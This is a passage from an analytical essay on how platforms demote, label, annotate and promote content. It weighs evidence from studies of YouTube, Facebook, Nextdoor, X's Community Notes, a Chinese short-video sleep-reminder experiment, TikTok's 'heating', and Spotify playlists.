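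This exception matters because the list of conspiracy videos has a selection problem. It included only videos that YouTube recommended often enough to reach the daily top 1,000, so once YouTube recommended fewer new conspiracy videos, fewer could join the list. Sharing of listed videos could then fall even if people shared as many conspiracy videos as before. The list of channels doesn't have this problem, and sharing from those channels didn't decline.

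The timing also fits poorly for the extreme channels. Buntain and colleagues cite a report that these channels' share of recommendations in one sample dropped from 7.8% to 0.4% in mid-February 2019, but sharing on Twitter and Reddit didn't fall noticeably until mid-May. Demotion on YouTube may well have reduced sharing elsewhere, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that recommendations fell on YouTube itself.

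### Fewer views, same behaviour

Facebook has used demotion more widely than YouTube. It reduces the reach of individual posts, of accounts that repeatedly share false stories and sometimes of whole subjects. Théro and Vincent studied Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders in 2022. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) cites their work as evidence that reducing visibility can lower engagement while leaving the content available. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that changes to the ranking reduced how much news people saw.

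These studies rely on comparisons over time, so other events could explain part of the change. Grüning and Katsaros's trials provide stronger evidence because they assigned users at random. They ran on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names and addresses. Each trial compared 50,000 people whose feeds hid offensive content with 50,000 whose feeds didn't.

The first trial, in 2022, hid a comment only after another member had reported it and a model had predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. This reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because people saw most of them before anyone reported them. Members could reveal the hidden comments but did so less than 1% of the time.

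The second trial, which began in November 2023, used software called Perspective to score each post and comment for toxicity almost as soon as it appeared, rather than waiting for reports. The feed hid everything that scored 0.70 or more, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The difference between the two trials is good evidence that speed matters for demotion as well as removal.

Yet neither trial detected an effect on how often people visited, how much they read or what they posted, including how often they wrote something offensive. Both trials had enough participants to detect very small effects. This finding is useful to companies that worry about losing engagement if they hide offensive posts.

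The researchers randomised readers, not authors, so the trials couldn't have detected whether people write fewer offensive posts when fewer neighbours react. An offensive post by someone in the test group was still visible to the control group, and authors in both groups lost the same share of their audience.

Nextdoor also differs from sites where strangers compete for attention. Facebook's test on borderline nudity, described earlier, found a gap in views that widened over three weeks. The Nextdoor and Facebook results are compatible if the feedback comes mainly from the ranking model's estimates of what people like, and much less from changes in the people.

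### The Facebook ranking failure

A demotion works only if the ranking system applies it. Between October 2021 and March 2022, Facebook's system repeatedly failed to do so.

The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) drew on an internal report about a "massive ranking failure" at Facebook. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Fact-checkers had reviewed posts from accounts that repeatedly shared false stories, but the system was distributing those posts instead of suppressing them. Views of the accounts' posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks but came back several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

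During the same period, the system also failed to demote posts that probably contained nudity or violence, and Russian state media that Facebook had promised after the invasion of Ukraine to stop recommending. The internal report estimated that the failure exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks", though this doesn't mean half of what people saw was harmful.

Meta spokesman Joe Osborne confirmed the incident to The Verge, saying the company had detected "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal measures. Meta traced the cause to a software bug. It said the bug had no meaningful long-term impact on its metrics and didn't affect posts that qualified for deletion. Osborne later said that the report had "vastly overstated" the bug, according to TechHQ.

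Both claims could be accurate. A 30% rise for one group of accounts at the peak may barely change an average over the whole platform and several months. Meta didn't publish enough data to determine how many extra views the bug caused.

*Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) described the fault as promoting posts that Facebook meant to demote. Views would also rise if the demotion stopped working. If a demotion normally halves a post's views, lifting the demotion doubles them, so a 30% increase could come from a demotion that failed on some posts or for part of the time.

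In either case, the fact-checkers had assessed the posts and Facebook had recorded the results, but the ranking software didn't act on them properly. Perfect fact-checking wouldn't have prevented the surge, and a second review wouldn't have revealed it, because the reviewers would have found that the decisions were right.

According to the internal documents, engineers introduced the fault in 2019, but it had no noticeable effect until October 2021. A platform can look for such faults by regularly comparing the views of demoted posts with those of similar posts it hasn't demoted. If the two groups start to get the same number of views, demotion has stopped working, even if the posts are still recorded as demoted.

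Outsiders have much less information about demotion, though some platforms now publish more. In August 2026, X released the code that affects a post's visibility in its main feed and began testing a tool that shows users which labels might limit their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The tool could help users discover and challenge mistaken demotions. It wouldn't necessarily reveal a fault like Facebook's, though, because a post can have the right label and still be ranked as if it had none.

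### Why labelled posts can look more popular

Platforms turned to warning labels partly to avoid accusations of censorship. *I Won the Election!* (Zannettou, 2021), one of the first studies of how these labels worked on Twitter, found that labelled tweets received more engagement than unlabelled ones. Some later papers cite this as an effect of moderation, but it doesn't show that labels make people share more.

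Twitter's staff and software were more likely to label a tweet about a heated subject from a prominent account, and such tweets would have spread widely anyway. Zannettou found that Republicans had shared 72% of the labelled tweets and Democrats 11%, so the labelled tweets weren't a cross-section of the site.

A made-up example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose there are 100 viral tweets with 50,000 likes and shares each, and 900 ordinary ones with 1,000 each. Twitter labels half of the viral tweets and none of the others, and the label cuts engagement by 20%. The labelled tweets then average 40,000 likes and shares, about 11 times the unlabelled average of 3,600, even though the label reduced their engagement.

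The same problem can make labels look more effective than they are. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the volunteer-written notes that X attaches to posts, cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In that count, misleading election posts without a visible note spread 13 times as fast as those with one. But because of how X selects notes, posts that cause bitter disagreement are less likely to get one, and they may also spread faster. A fair test has to compare labeled and unlabeled posts that were spreading at the same rate before the label appeared.

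### What a missing label suggests

Labels can also affect posts that don't carry them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. In online experiments, they put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. Compared with a control group that saw no warnings, participants believed the marked headlines a little less but rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, presumably because participants could no longer take a missing warning as a sign of approval.

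Readers can reasonably trust an unlabelled post only slightly more than they would if no posts were labelled. Suppose half of the posts on a subject are false and fact-checkers label 20% of the false ones. Of every 100 posts, 10 get a label, and 40 of the other 90 are false. The chance that an unlabelled post is false is therefore 44%, down from 50%. A reader who mistakenly thinks that fact-checkers catch 80% of false posts would put the chance at 17%.

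The harm therefore comes from readers overestimating how much the platform checks. Labelling more posts helps, and telling readers that most posts they see have not been checked would also help. The concern for the feedback loop is that labelling one false post could shift some of its likes and shares to another.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

On X, volunteers write most of the context that appears under misleading posts, in what the company calls Community Notes. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful or unhelpful, and X shows it only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

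X publishes the method. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

rating = *m* + *u* + *n* + *a* × *b*

Here *m* is the average rating across all notes, *u* is how generous this rater tends to be and *n* is how helpful people in general find the note. In the last term, which covers political taste, *a* is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints and *b* is how much the note appeals to one end of that scale. The software estimates all of these from past ratings and shows a note if *n* is high enough.

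Suppose 90% of left-leaning raters and 10% of right-leaning raters find one note helpful, while 70% of each group find another helpful. If 80% of the raters lean left, the first note wins a simple vote by 74% to 70%, but its support comes mostly from left-leaning raters. When the two groups count equally, the first note averages 50% and the second 70%, so X's method ranks the second note higher.

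This makes it difficult for one political side to take over the system, but it also means a correct note may never appear if the two sides can't agree on it. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, and compared them with data on political positions in 13 countries. They conclude that the notes are least reliable on divisive subjects, where voters may need them most.

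### Most notes never appear, and the rest are late

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. Only 10% appeared on a post, and 30% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so about 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas similarly found that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes had never reached the public (Fortune, 2025).

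Some of those notes should have failed, since volunteers can propose a note on a post that doesn't need one. The bigger concern is notes that fail because too few people rate them. Among about 30,000 notes on health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% never received enough votes for a verdict.

This shortage is getting worse. X has allowed AI systems to write notes since July 2025, and the number of notes grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that ratings per note fell by 35% over the same period, so the total number of ratings rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). As with the review queues described earlier, adding notes faster than people can rate them doesn't help much.

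Notes that do succeed take a long time. On health posts, the median time from the post to the first note was 10.4 hours, and a verdict took another 7.2. Research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that about 80% of the engagement with a post has usually happened by the time a note appears on X. The two findings are consistent if the rate of engagement halves every seven or eight hours, because about 80% of it would then be over after 17.6 hours, the two delays combined.

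Reusing notes is one way to save time. *Community Notes Across Platforms* tested whether notes from X could apply to posts making the same claim on Bluesky, another social network, and found that some of those posts appeared after the note was available. Reuse would work much like a match bank and carry the same danger. If 30% of displayed notes later disappear, a system that copies each note as soon as raters approve it will also copy many that they later reject.

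### What notes do to sharing

Studies seem to conflict on whether notes reduce the spread of misinformation. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two studies that share some authors. One found that showing notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, while the other found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Some studies measure what happens to a post once a note appears on it. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues) measured whether misinformation on the whole site became less popular after X introduced the feature. Notes can have a large effect on the posts they appear on and still have almost no effect on the popularity of misinformation across the site.

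Suppose a note appears after 80% of a post's spread has happened and cuts the remaining 20% by 61%. It then prevents about 12% of the total spread. *Needs More Ratings* also cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. If a note prevents 12% of the spread of each of the other 9%, and all the posts are equally popular, notes reduce the combined spread by about 1%. Few platform-wide studies could detect a change that small.

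This calculation leaves out some benefits. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, reported that in Twitter's early tests people were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet after reading a note about it. Notes also make authors more likely to delete their posts, which ends the spread without any decision by the platform. But authors don't appear to lose many followers because of notes, so notes do little to limit the spread of their later posts.

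### Whether the ranking responds to a note

Twitter never demoted a post for having a Community Note, according to Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark*. Meta also chose not to demote posts with notes when it replaced fact-checking in the United States with its own notes in 2025. It said that a note means only that people thought a post needed more context, not that the post is false, and that it wanted a less punitive system.

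So Meta's change replaced one kind of label with another and also removed a demotion, because a fact-checker's rating used to reduce a post's reach and a note doesn't. Outside the United States, the old system continues, and a post that fact-checkers rate false can still lose distribution under Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. Notes were also rare at first. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported that Meta had published only 6% of the notes people had written.

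A note can still affect the ranking indirectly, and this is the main way a label can slow a feedback loop. Platformer points out that if a note discourages readers from liking or sharing a post, the recommender will predict less engagement and show the post to fewer people.

But the effect depends on which reactions the ranking rewards. Under the Twitter weights given earlier, which strongly favour replies, Post B scored about 0.22, mostly because of its 30% chance of a like. Suppose a note halves its likes and retweets but starts an argument that raises the chance of a reply from 0.2% to 1%. The new score is 0.075 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.355, so the post ranks higher even though half as many people endorse it.

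These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that notes commonly have this effect, but a platform could prevent it by not counting replies to a post once the post has a note. X may already have the software for this. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an outsider who read the code that X published in December 2026, describes internal labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. A post with the label for replies gets no ranking credit for its predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched this on, and the labels weren't designed for posts with notes.

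### Where the audience goes

People who want a particular kind of content may look for it elsewhere when a platform restricts it. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) projected how many posts anti-vaccine pages and groups would have had without Facebook's new removal policies, and compared this with the actual number. Pages had 51% fewer posts than projected, and groups had 63% fewer.

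Engagement with the pages also fell, by 37%, but in the groups it rose to 52% above the projection. The groups had only 37% of the expected posts but 152% of the expected engagement, so each remaining post attracted, on average, about four times as much engagement as predicted. Pro-vaccine pages also had 26% fewer posts than expected, which suggests that the policies affected some content they weren't meant to target.

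A projection can't prove that the policies caused these changes, because interest in vaccines was changing quickly at the time. But the study shows why counting removed posts is a poor measure of success, since Facebook removed a lot and people in the groups gave more attention to what was left.

Audiences also move between sites. In May 2020, YouTube removed *Plandemic*, a film full of false claims about the coronavirus. Buntain and colleagues found that tweets linking to the original stopped almost at once, but people kept sharing reposted copies for the rest of the month and also linked to the film on BitChute, a video site with little moderation. They suggest that demoting the film might have avoided this, because the removal let its supporters present it as censored. That is plausible, but one case isn't enough to establish what demotion would have done.

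### Comparing the options

| Option | Speed | Reversibility | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Immediate once someone decides, but detection and review can take days | The platform can restore the post, but much of its audience has moved on | Ends the post's views; with a notice, it made Facebook users less likely to repeat the offence | It comes too late, or people turn to copies and substitutes |
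| Demotion | Almost immediate if software scores new posts; slow if it waits for reports | Easy to lift, but authors who don't know about it can't appeal | Randomised trials found large cuts in views and no change in behaviour | It misses new sources, or stops working without anyone noticing |
| Warning label | Depends on how fast staff or software can judge the post | Easy to take off, but people who saw it may never learn that it was wrong | Experiments found a modest effect on belief; comparisons of real posts suffer from selection | Readers assume that someone has checked the unlabelled posts |
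| Community Note | Often more than 17 hours | Later ratings can remove it, as happened to 30% of displayed notes | Probably a large effect on what remains of a post's spread, and a small one overall | It never appears, or appears after most people have seen the post |

When a platform isn't sure whether a post is harmful, it can do better by removing the post or leaving it alone than by demoting it. Suppose a post has a 40% chance of being harmful and would get another 10,000 views. Each view does three units of harm if the post is harmful and one unit of good if it isn't. Leaving the post alone has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10,000 × 3 = 12,000 units. Removing it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10,000 × 1 = 6,000 units, because the platform gives up the good the post might have done. Halving its views has an expected loss of 9,000 units, halfway between the two. If the chance of harm were only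 10%, leaving the post alone would be best, and demotion would again come second.

Demotion is the best choice only if this pattern doesn't hold. For example, removal may do harm beyond the lost views, such as a strike against an innocent person's account or a campaign against supposed censorship. The post may also break no rule, so removing it would be unfair even if the post did some harm.

Demoting a video in recommendations but not in search can also be better than either removing it or leaving it alone, if unrequested views do more harm than requested ones. Under its policy, YouTube stopped recommending conspiracy videos to people who hadn't asked for them, but anyone could still find them by searching, including researchers and journalists. This justification is weaker in a feed where most of a post's views come from people who chose to follow its author, because demotion then hides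 the post from the people who asked to see it.

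## Promoting items by hand

Platforms also boost posts by hand to introduce new creators, please business partners or spread public-service messages. Unless someone labels the resulting clicks as coming from promotion, the recommender learns from them as if the posts had become popular without it.

The most detailed evidence on what happens next comes from a campaign that was supposed to get people off their phones.

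### The sleep-reminder experiment

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours on the app. For the campaign, 28 celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, in which they told viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to go to sleep.

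The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a treatment group and boosted the clips for them between 1 and 5 a.m. Everyone else got the usual ranking. For each user and video, the software calculated

score = *f*(user, video, context) + *b* × *I*

Here *f* is the ordinary personalised score, which depends on the user's past behaviour, the video and circumstances such as the time of day. The bonus *b* is a fixed amount that the platform didn't disclose. *I* equals 1 only if the video is a sleep reminder, the user is in the treatment group, the time is between 1 and 5 a.m., and the user hasn't yet received a reminder. Otherwise it is 0.

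The boost therefore added a clip only to the feeds of users whose ordinary score for it was already close to the cutoff. If a clip needs a score of 0.80 to appear and the bonus is 0.05, a user whose ordinary score is 0.77 will get it, and a user whose score is 0.60 won't. Once a clip had appeared, the bonus switched off for that user, so nobody got more than one boosted showing.

Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group, all of whom had used the app on the first day. A reminder clip appeared in the feeds of 18.48% of the treatment group and 2.26% of the control group, where clips could still appear on their ordinary scores. The boost therefore added a reminder clip to the feeds of about 16,200 more people.

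### More viewing, not less

During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages cover everyone assigned to the treatment group, including the four-fifths who never received a clip. To estimate the effect on people who received a clip because of the boost, the researchers in effect divided the difference in use by the 16.22-percentage-point difference in exposure.

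| Extra use compared with the control group | Everyone assigned | Those who got a clip because of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use, during the campaign | 14.75% | 92.85% |
| Total use, during the campaign | 2.18% | 13.51% |
| Late-night use, first week afterwards | 6.93% | 43.14% |
| Late-night use, eighth week afterwards | 3.60% | 22.33% |
| Total use, first six weeks afterwards | 0.8% to 1.0% | 4.9% to 6.0% |

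The effect on late-night use halved as soon as the campaign ended, but it was still clear eight weeks later. The lasting effect on total use is much less certain. It wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign, and the researchers couldn't detect it in the seventh and eighth weeks.

The 92.85% increase is measured against average late-night use among all users, about a third of whom never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. It therefore doesn't mean that people who got a clip nearly doubled their late-night viewing. Measured against the average for people who did open the app in those hours, the increase is about 60%. It would be lower still if the people who got clips were heavier night-time users than most, which is likely, since they had more chances to get one.

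People who never opened the app at night also serve as a check, because the boost couldn't reach them. Their use was the same in both groups. The researchers repeated the check with people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, and found that late-night use was about 2% lower among treated users. The difference is barely distinguishable from chance, but it hints that the reminders may have slightly reduced late-night use, as intended, among people who weren't already staying up.

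### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". It goes like this:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimates how much some users like celebrity content, so it shows them little.
2. Because they see little of it, the logs contain few responses that could correct the estimate.
3. The boost puts a celebrity clip in their feeds, and some of them respond well to it.
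4. The recommender trains on those responses and changes what it shows them.
5. The boost ends, but the improved feed remains, so they keep watching more than before.

The researchers' mathematical model adds a threshold. Let *θ* be the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best and *m* the recommender's current estimate. New data move the estimate to

(1 − *ω*)*m* + *ωθ*

where *ω* is the weight of the new data. Changing the recommendations has a cost, so the platform does it only if the estimate moves far enough. Suppose the best share for a user is 10%, the estimate is 2%, and the platform acts only on a change of more than three percentage points. Routine data with a weight of 0.2 move the estimate by 1.6 points, to 3.6%, and nothing happens. If the boost produces data with a weight of 0.6, the estimate moves by 4.8 points, to 6.8%, and the feed changes. In the model, people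 watch more as the feed gets closer to the share that suits them.

During the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the feeds of all users assigned to treatment rose from 3.92% to 4.07%, a relative increase of 3.85%. Anime rose by 2.19%, celebrity entertainment by 1.46% and sport by 1.20%. Videos about books fell by 2.42%, current affairs by 1.83% and cars by 1.47%. Most of these shifts continued for the next eight weeks. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment, and this relationship was statistically strong.

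But celebrity videos themselves gained less than games, anime or astrology. If the recommender had mainly discovered an unmet demand for celebrity videos, we would expect them to gain the most. After the campaign their relative gain shrank to 0.58%, a rise from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.04%. Even if the whole increase was in the feeds of people who got a clip because of the boost, celebrity videos rose to only about 2.10% of those feeds.

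Time of day could explain the same shifts more simply, because the ordinary score depends on it and treated users watched more at night. If the recommender shows more games and anime at 2 a.m. and more news in the daytime, extra night-time viewing would change a user's average feed without the recommender learning anything new about that user. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour of the night would help settle this.

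Luo and colleagues also split users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had been getting. They expected the largest change in the middle, because the recommender had already learned that users at the top liked celebrities, and its estimates for those at the bottom had probably settled too. Among all users assigned, the share of celebrity videos changed by −0.05%, 1.13%, 1.71%, 0.62% and 0.62%, in order from the group that had been getting the most celebrity content to the group that had been getting the least.

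The order fits the prediction, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. The same theory could also have explained a larger change among the people who had been getting the least celebrity content than in any other group, because the recommender might have underestimated their interest the most.

### Novelty, persuasion and spillovers

Novelty is a poor explanation for the extra viewing, which spread to other videos and lasted for weeks. If novelty were the cause, the increase should have been limited to the novel clips and ended once people had seen them.

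Persuasion is harder to rule out. A favourite actor chatting at 2 a.m. could make the app seem like good company, or remind people that celebrities post there. The researchers argue that such an effect would fade when the campaign ended, but the late-night effect did fade, losing half its size in a week and shrinking further after that. Some people may also have got into the habit of staying up.

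Luo and colleagues tested whether the clips worked like advertisements for celebrity content by measuring separately how many videos of each kind the recommender served and how likely people were to watch them. People became slightly more likely to watch what they were served in almost every category, and the increases were not significantly related to how closely a category overlapped with celebrity content. The researchers conclude that the recommender got better at choosing videos within each category. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if people had become more enthusiastic about the app in general. The best evidence against this second explanation is that people watched no more live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't select. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because people could become keener on short videos without wanting to watch live streams.

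Spillovers between the two groups probably made the measured effect smaller. Both groups used the same recommender, so if treated users' responses changed a shared part of the model, the control group's feeds would have moved in the same direction. This reduction was probably minor because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group.

Spillovers are a problem for the learning explanation, however. A recommender can learn a lot from thousands of people's responses to the same 28 celebrities, but it would apply most of what it learned to both groups. A lasting difference between the groups must come mainly from what it learned about individuals, and each treated person responded to only one boosted clip.

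### Can one clip do this much?

A user who gets 400 videos a day gets about 3,200 during the eight-day campaign, so one boosted clip is 0.03% of the feed. If baseline viewing is 1.8 hours a day, a 13.51% increase is about 15 minutes. It seems very unlikely that a 30-second video telling people to go to bed could directly cause that much extra viewing.

It is more believable that the clip starts a chain, in which someone watches it to the end, the recommender offers a few related videos, and the person's responses to them provide more data. But the chain would have to be very strong. Fifteen minutes is about 16 videos at the typical user's pace, or 130 over the campaign. In the loop model, turning one view into 130 requires a gain above 0.99.

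The measured changes in the feed also look too small to explain the 13.51% increase in viewing. Together, the categories that gained share during the campaign took over only about 0.4% of the feed for everyone assigned, which corresponds to less than 3% for those who got a clip because of the boost. These changes could produce that increase only if the recommender also made much better choices within categories.

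The effect could be unusually large partly because the formula added a fixed bonus, so the clips mainly reached people for whom they had nearly qualified already. These people were on the app and, by the recommender's estimate, fairly interested in celebrities. A clip forced on every user might have a much smaller effect.

Because assignment was random and the weekly estimate is 15 times its standard error, the experiment is good evidence that the campaign increased late-night use, but it is much weaker evidence about why. The platform could test the learning explanation by showing the clips to everyone in a new treatment group but leaving the responses of half the group out of the training data. If both halves then increased their watching by the same amount, the recommender's learning wouldn't be the cause.

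Even if the explanation is right, learning what people will watch at 2 a.m. doesn't show what is good for them. The boost worked against the campaign's purpose, and nothing in the recommender's objective, which was to maximise viewing time, would have corrected that.

### TikTok's heating button

TikTok's staff have promoted videos more directly. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) described a practice called "heating", in which staff pick a video and push it into For You feeds until it reaches a chosen number of views. The article drew on internal documents and six current and former employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance.

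An internal guide, the *MINT Heating Playbook*, put heated videos at 1% to 2% of total daily views. TikTok gave a much smaller number in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*. It said that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds, and that only a few people could approve videos for promotion in the United States.

Both figures can be right if TikTok's is a share of videos and the guide's is a share of views. If a million videos had a billion views in total, the average would be 1,000 views each. If staff heated 0.002% of the videos, or 20, and those got 1% of the views, each would average 500,000. That is 500 times the overall average, or 1,000 times if the share of views were 2%. Such a gap is quite plausible, since most videos get few views and heating is meant to get many.

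However, TikTok's phrase "videos in For You feeds" could also mean that the 0.002% is a share of all the times a video appeared in a feed, which would be close to a share of views. The two figures would then differ by a factor of at least 500, and only a difference in period or country could reconcile them. TikTok's figure was for the United States, and the guide's may not have been.

The guide's count includes all views of heated videos, including any they would have got anyway and any the recommender added after the push ended, so neither number measures how many views heating caused.

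TikTok said it used promotion to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. Tubefilter (2023) pointed out that the company has an obvious interest in giving newly arrived stars an early success so that they stay. The Rolling Stones, for example, had joined the day before Forbes published its report. Promoting celebrities can conflict with promoting new creators, because a famous band takes a slot that could have gone to an unknown one, and the famous band already has an audience that would look for it.

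Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating would be a first step. The 2023 figures may not describe TikTok today, especially in the United States, where a new joint venture was announced in January 2026. In a letter to the venture that May, Senator Markey's office (2026) discussed how thoroughly the company should check TikTok's source code for manipulation, since longer checks mean slower updates. Checking the code could reveal a heating tool, but an auditor would need a record of each use to see which videos staff chose to heat.

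### One random vote

Heating adds thousands of views, but a much smaller push can also have a lasting effect. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. MIT News reported that they randomly manipulated comment ratings over five months, in an experiment covering 101,281 comments. Ordinarily, a comment's high score could reflect its quality or early votes that attracted more votes. Because the random votes were unrelated to quality, the researchers could measure the effect of early votes separately.

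An artificial upvote made readers 32% more likely to rate a comment positively and raised its final rating by 25% on average, according to the study's abstract, which The Living Library reproduced. An artificial downvote didn't have the opposite effect, because readers tended to correct it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, described the result as path dependence, meaning a comment's final rating depends partly on which votes came first.

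The researchers attributed the herding to changed opinions, more people voting, and a general tendency on the site to vote up rather than down. The size of the effect varied with the topic and with whether the earlier votes came from friends or enemies. The asymmetry might therefore be weaker on a site where people are more willing to vote things down.

This suggests that a platform's mistaken boost is more likely to last than its mistaken mark against a post. But readers could correct the unfair votes only because they still saw the comments. A demoted post loses most of its readers, so we shouldn't expect readers to correct mistaken demotions in the same way.

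### Playlists on Spotify

Spotify runs playlists with millions of followers, and its staff choose the songs for some of them. Measuring how much a playlist helps a song is hard because songs are often already becoming popular when they are added.

In *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (2018), Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel used several methods to separate a playlist's effect from a song's growing popularity. In one, they compared how often people streamed a song before and after it joined a major playlist, and before and after it left. If the song were simply becoming popular, we might see streams rise when it joined but not drop suddenly when it left. A drop isn't conclusive, though, because curators may remove songs that listeners are tiring of.

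Aguiar and Waldfogel's comparison of songs just above and below a cut-off is more convincing. Some Spotify playlists contain the 50 most popular songs, as chosen by software. The songs ranked 50th and 51st are almost equally popular, but only the 50th is on the list. If streams jump between those two positions, the list is the most likely cause. The published version of the research, *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (2021), reports large and statistically significant effects of getting onto a playlist.

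A top-50 list is a feedback loop with no curator, but a list of new music depends on curators' own judgment because the songs have little or no listening history. A poor choice takes up a slot that could have helped listeners discover a better song.

Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, in *Platform Power Struggle*, studied how Spotify used those slots between 2017 and 2020. As Spotify expanded its playlists, independent record labels' share of its new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Spotify promoted new independent songs more than their later success seemed to justify, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels.

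An earlier study by Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel found something similar in the order of songs on Spotify's New Music Friday playlists in 2017. Their test compares songs that curators ranked equally. If one group then does better than another, curators had underrated it. By this test, the rankings favoured songs from independent labels and, less clearly, songs by women.

The test depends on later success being a fair measure of what a song deserved. A major label can advertise its songs and put them on its own playlists. An independent song of the same quality may do worse later because it lacks this promotion, and the test would count it as overrated by Spotify. The apparent favouritism could therefore partly be curators recognising good songs that had less support elsewhere. Favouring independent songs could also have been in Spotify's interest, because the growth in independent music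 helps to explain a reported decline in the major labels' share of its royalty payments.

### Editors against an algorithm

A news site can test human choices more directly by letting an editor pick the stories for some readers and an algorithm pick them for others. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) reports such a field experiment with a major German news outlet. The trial ran from December 2017 to April 2018, according to its registration.

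The algorithm could get more engagement than the editor, but only with enough data about the reader. An early version of *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2020) reports that the editor did better with readers the site had little data on and when news was breaking. This is because an algorithm that predicts clicks from earlier clicks has none to learn from when the reader or the story is new, while an editor can tell that an earthquake matters before anyone has clicked on the story.

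The editor's advantage with new readers didn't last long. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021), a later version of the paper, found that personal data helped the algorithm much more than data about readers in general, but the benefit of more personal data levelled off quickly. A site that replaces its editors with an algorithm may therefore gain clicks from regular readers and lose them from new ones.

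The experiment tested one algorithm on one outlet, and the researchers caution that the findings may apply only to news sites that depend on advertising. Recommenders have also changed since 2018. A recommender that analyses an article's text can estimate who will read it before anyone has, so the editor's advantage with breaking news may be smaller now. Measuring engagement also favours the algorithm, because an editor may knowingly feature an important story prominently even though few people will open it.

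### When a push helps discovery and when it locks in a choice

Promoting an item by hand is most useful when the recommender has little data about it. Suppose 8% of viewers would like a new video, and the recommender shows it to 20 people. There is a 19% chance that none of them likes it, and the recommender may then stop showing the video because of bad luck. If staff guarantee it 1,000 views, about 80 people will like it, and the recommender can estimate its appeal to within about two percentage points. Staff's reasons for picking the video then matter little, because the recommender can rank it using viewers' responses.

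If a recommender ranks videos by total likes instead of likes per view, promoting a video by hand can put it above a better one. Suppose staff promote video A to 1,000 people and 3% like it, which gives it 30 likes. Video B is better, with 8% of viewers liking it, but only 100 people have seen it, so it has eight likes. A ranks above B because of the promotion.

Whether the push does lasting harm depends on whether B still gets shown. If the recommender gives each video views in proportion to its likes, B gets more likes per view than A and overtakes it after the two videos get about 1,900 more views in total, so the push does little lasting harm. If the recommender shows only the video with the most likes, nobody sees B again, and A stays on top for as long as the recommender uses that rule.

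If the two videos are equally good, B doesn't catch up even when views are in proportion to likes. A started with 30 of the 38 likes, and on average it will keep that share of the views. This fits the Music Lab results, in which the success of songs of middling quality was the hardest to predict. Staff who choose among many items of similar quality, as playlist curators and TikTok's promoters often must, therefore decide much of the outcome themselves.

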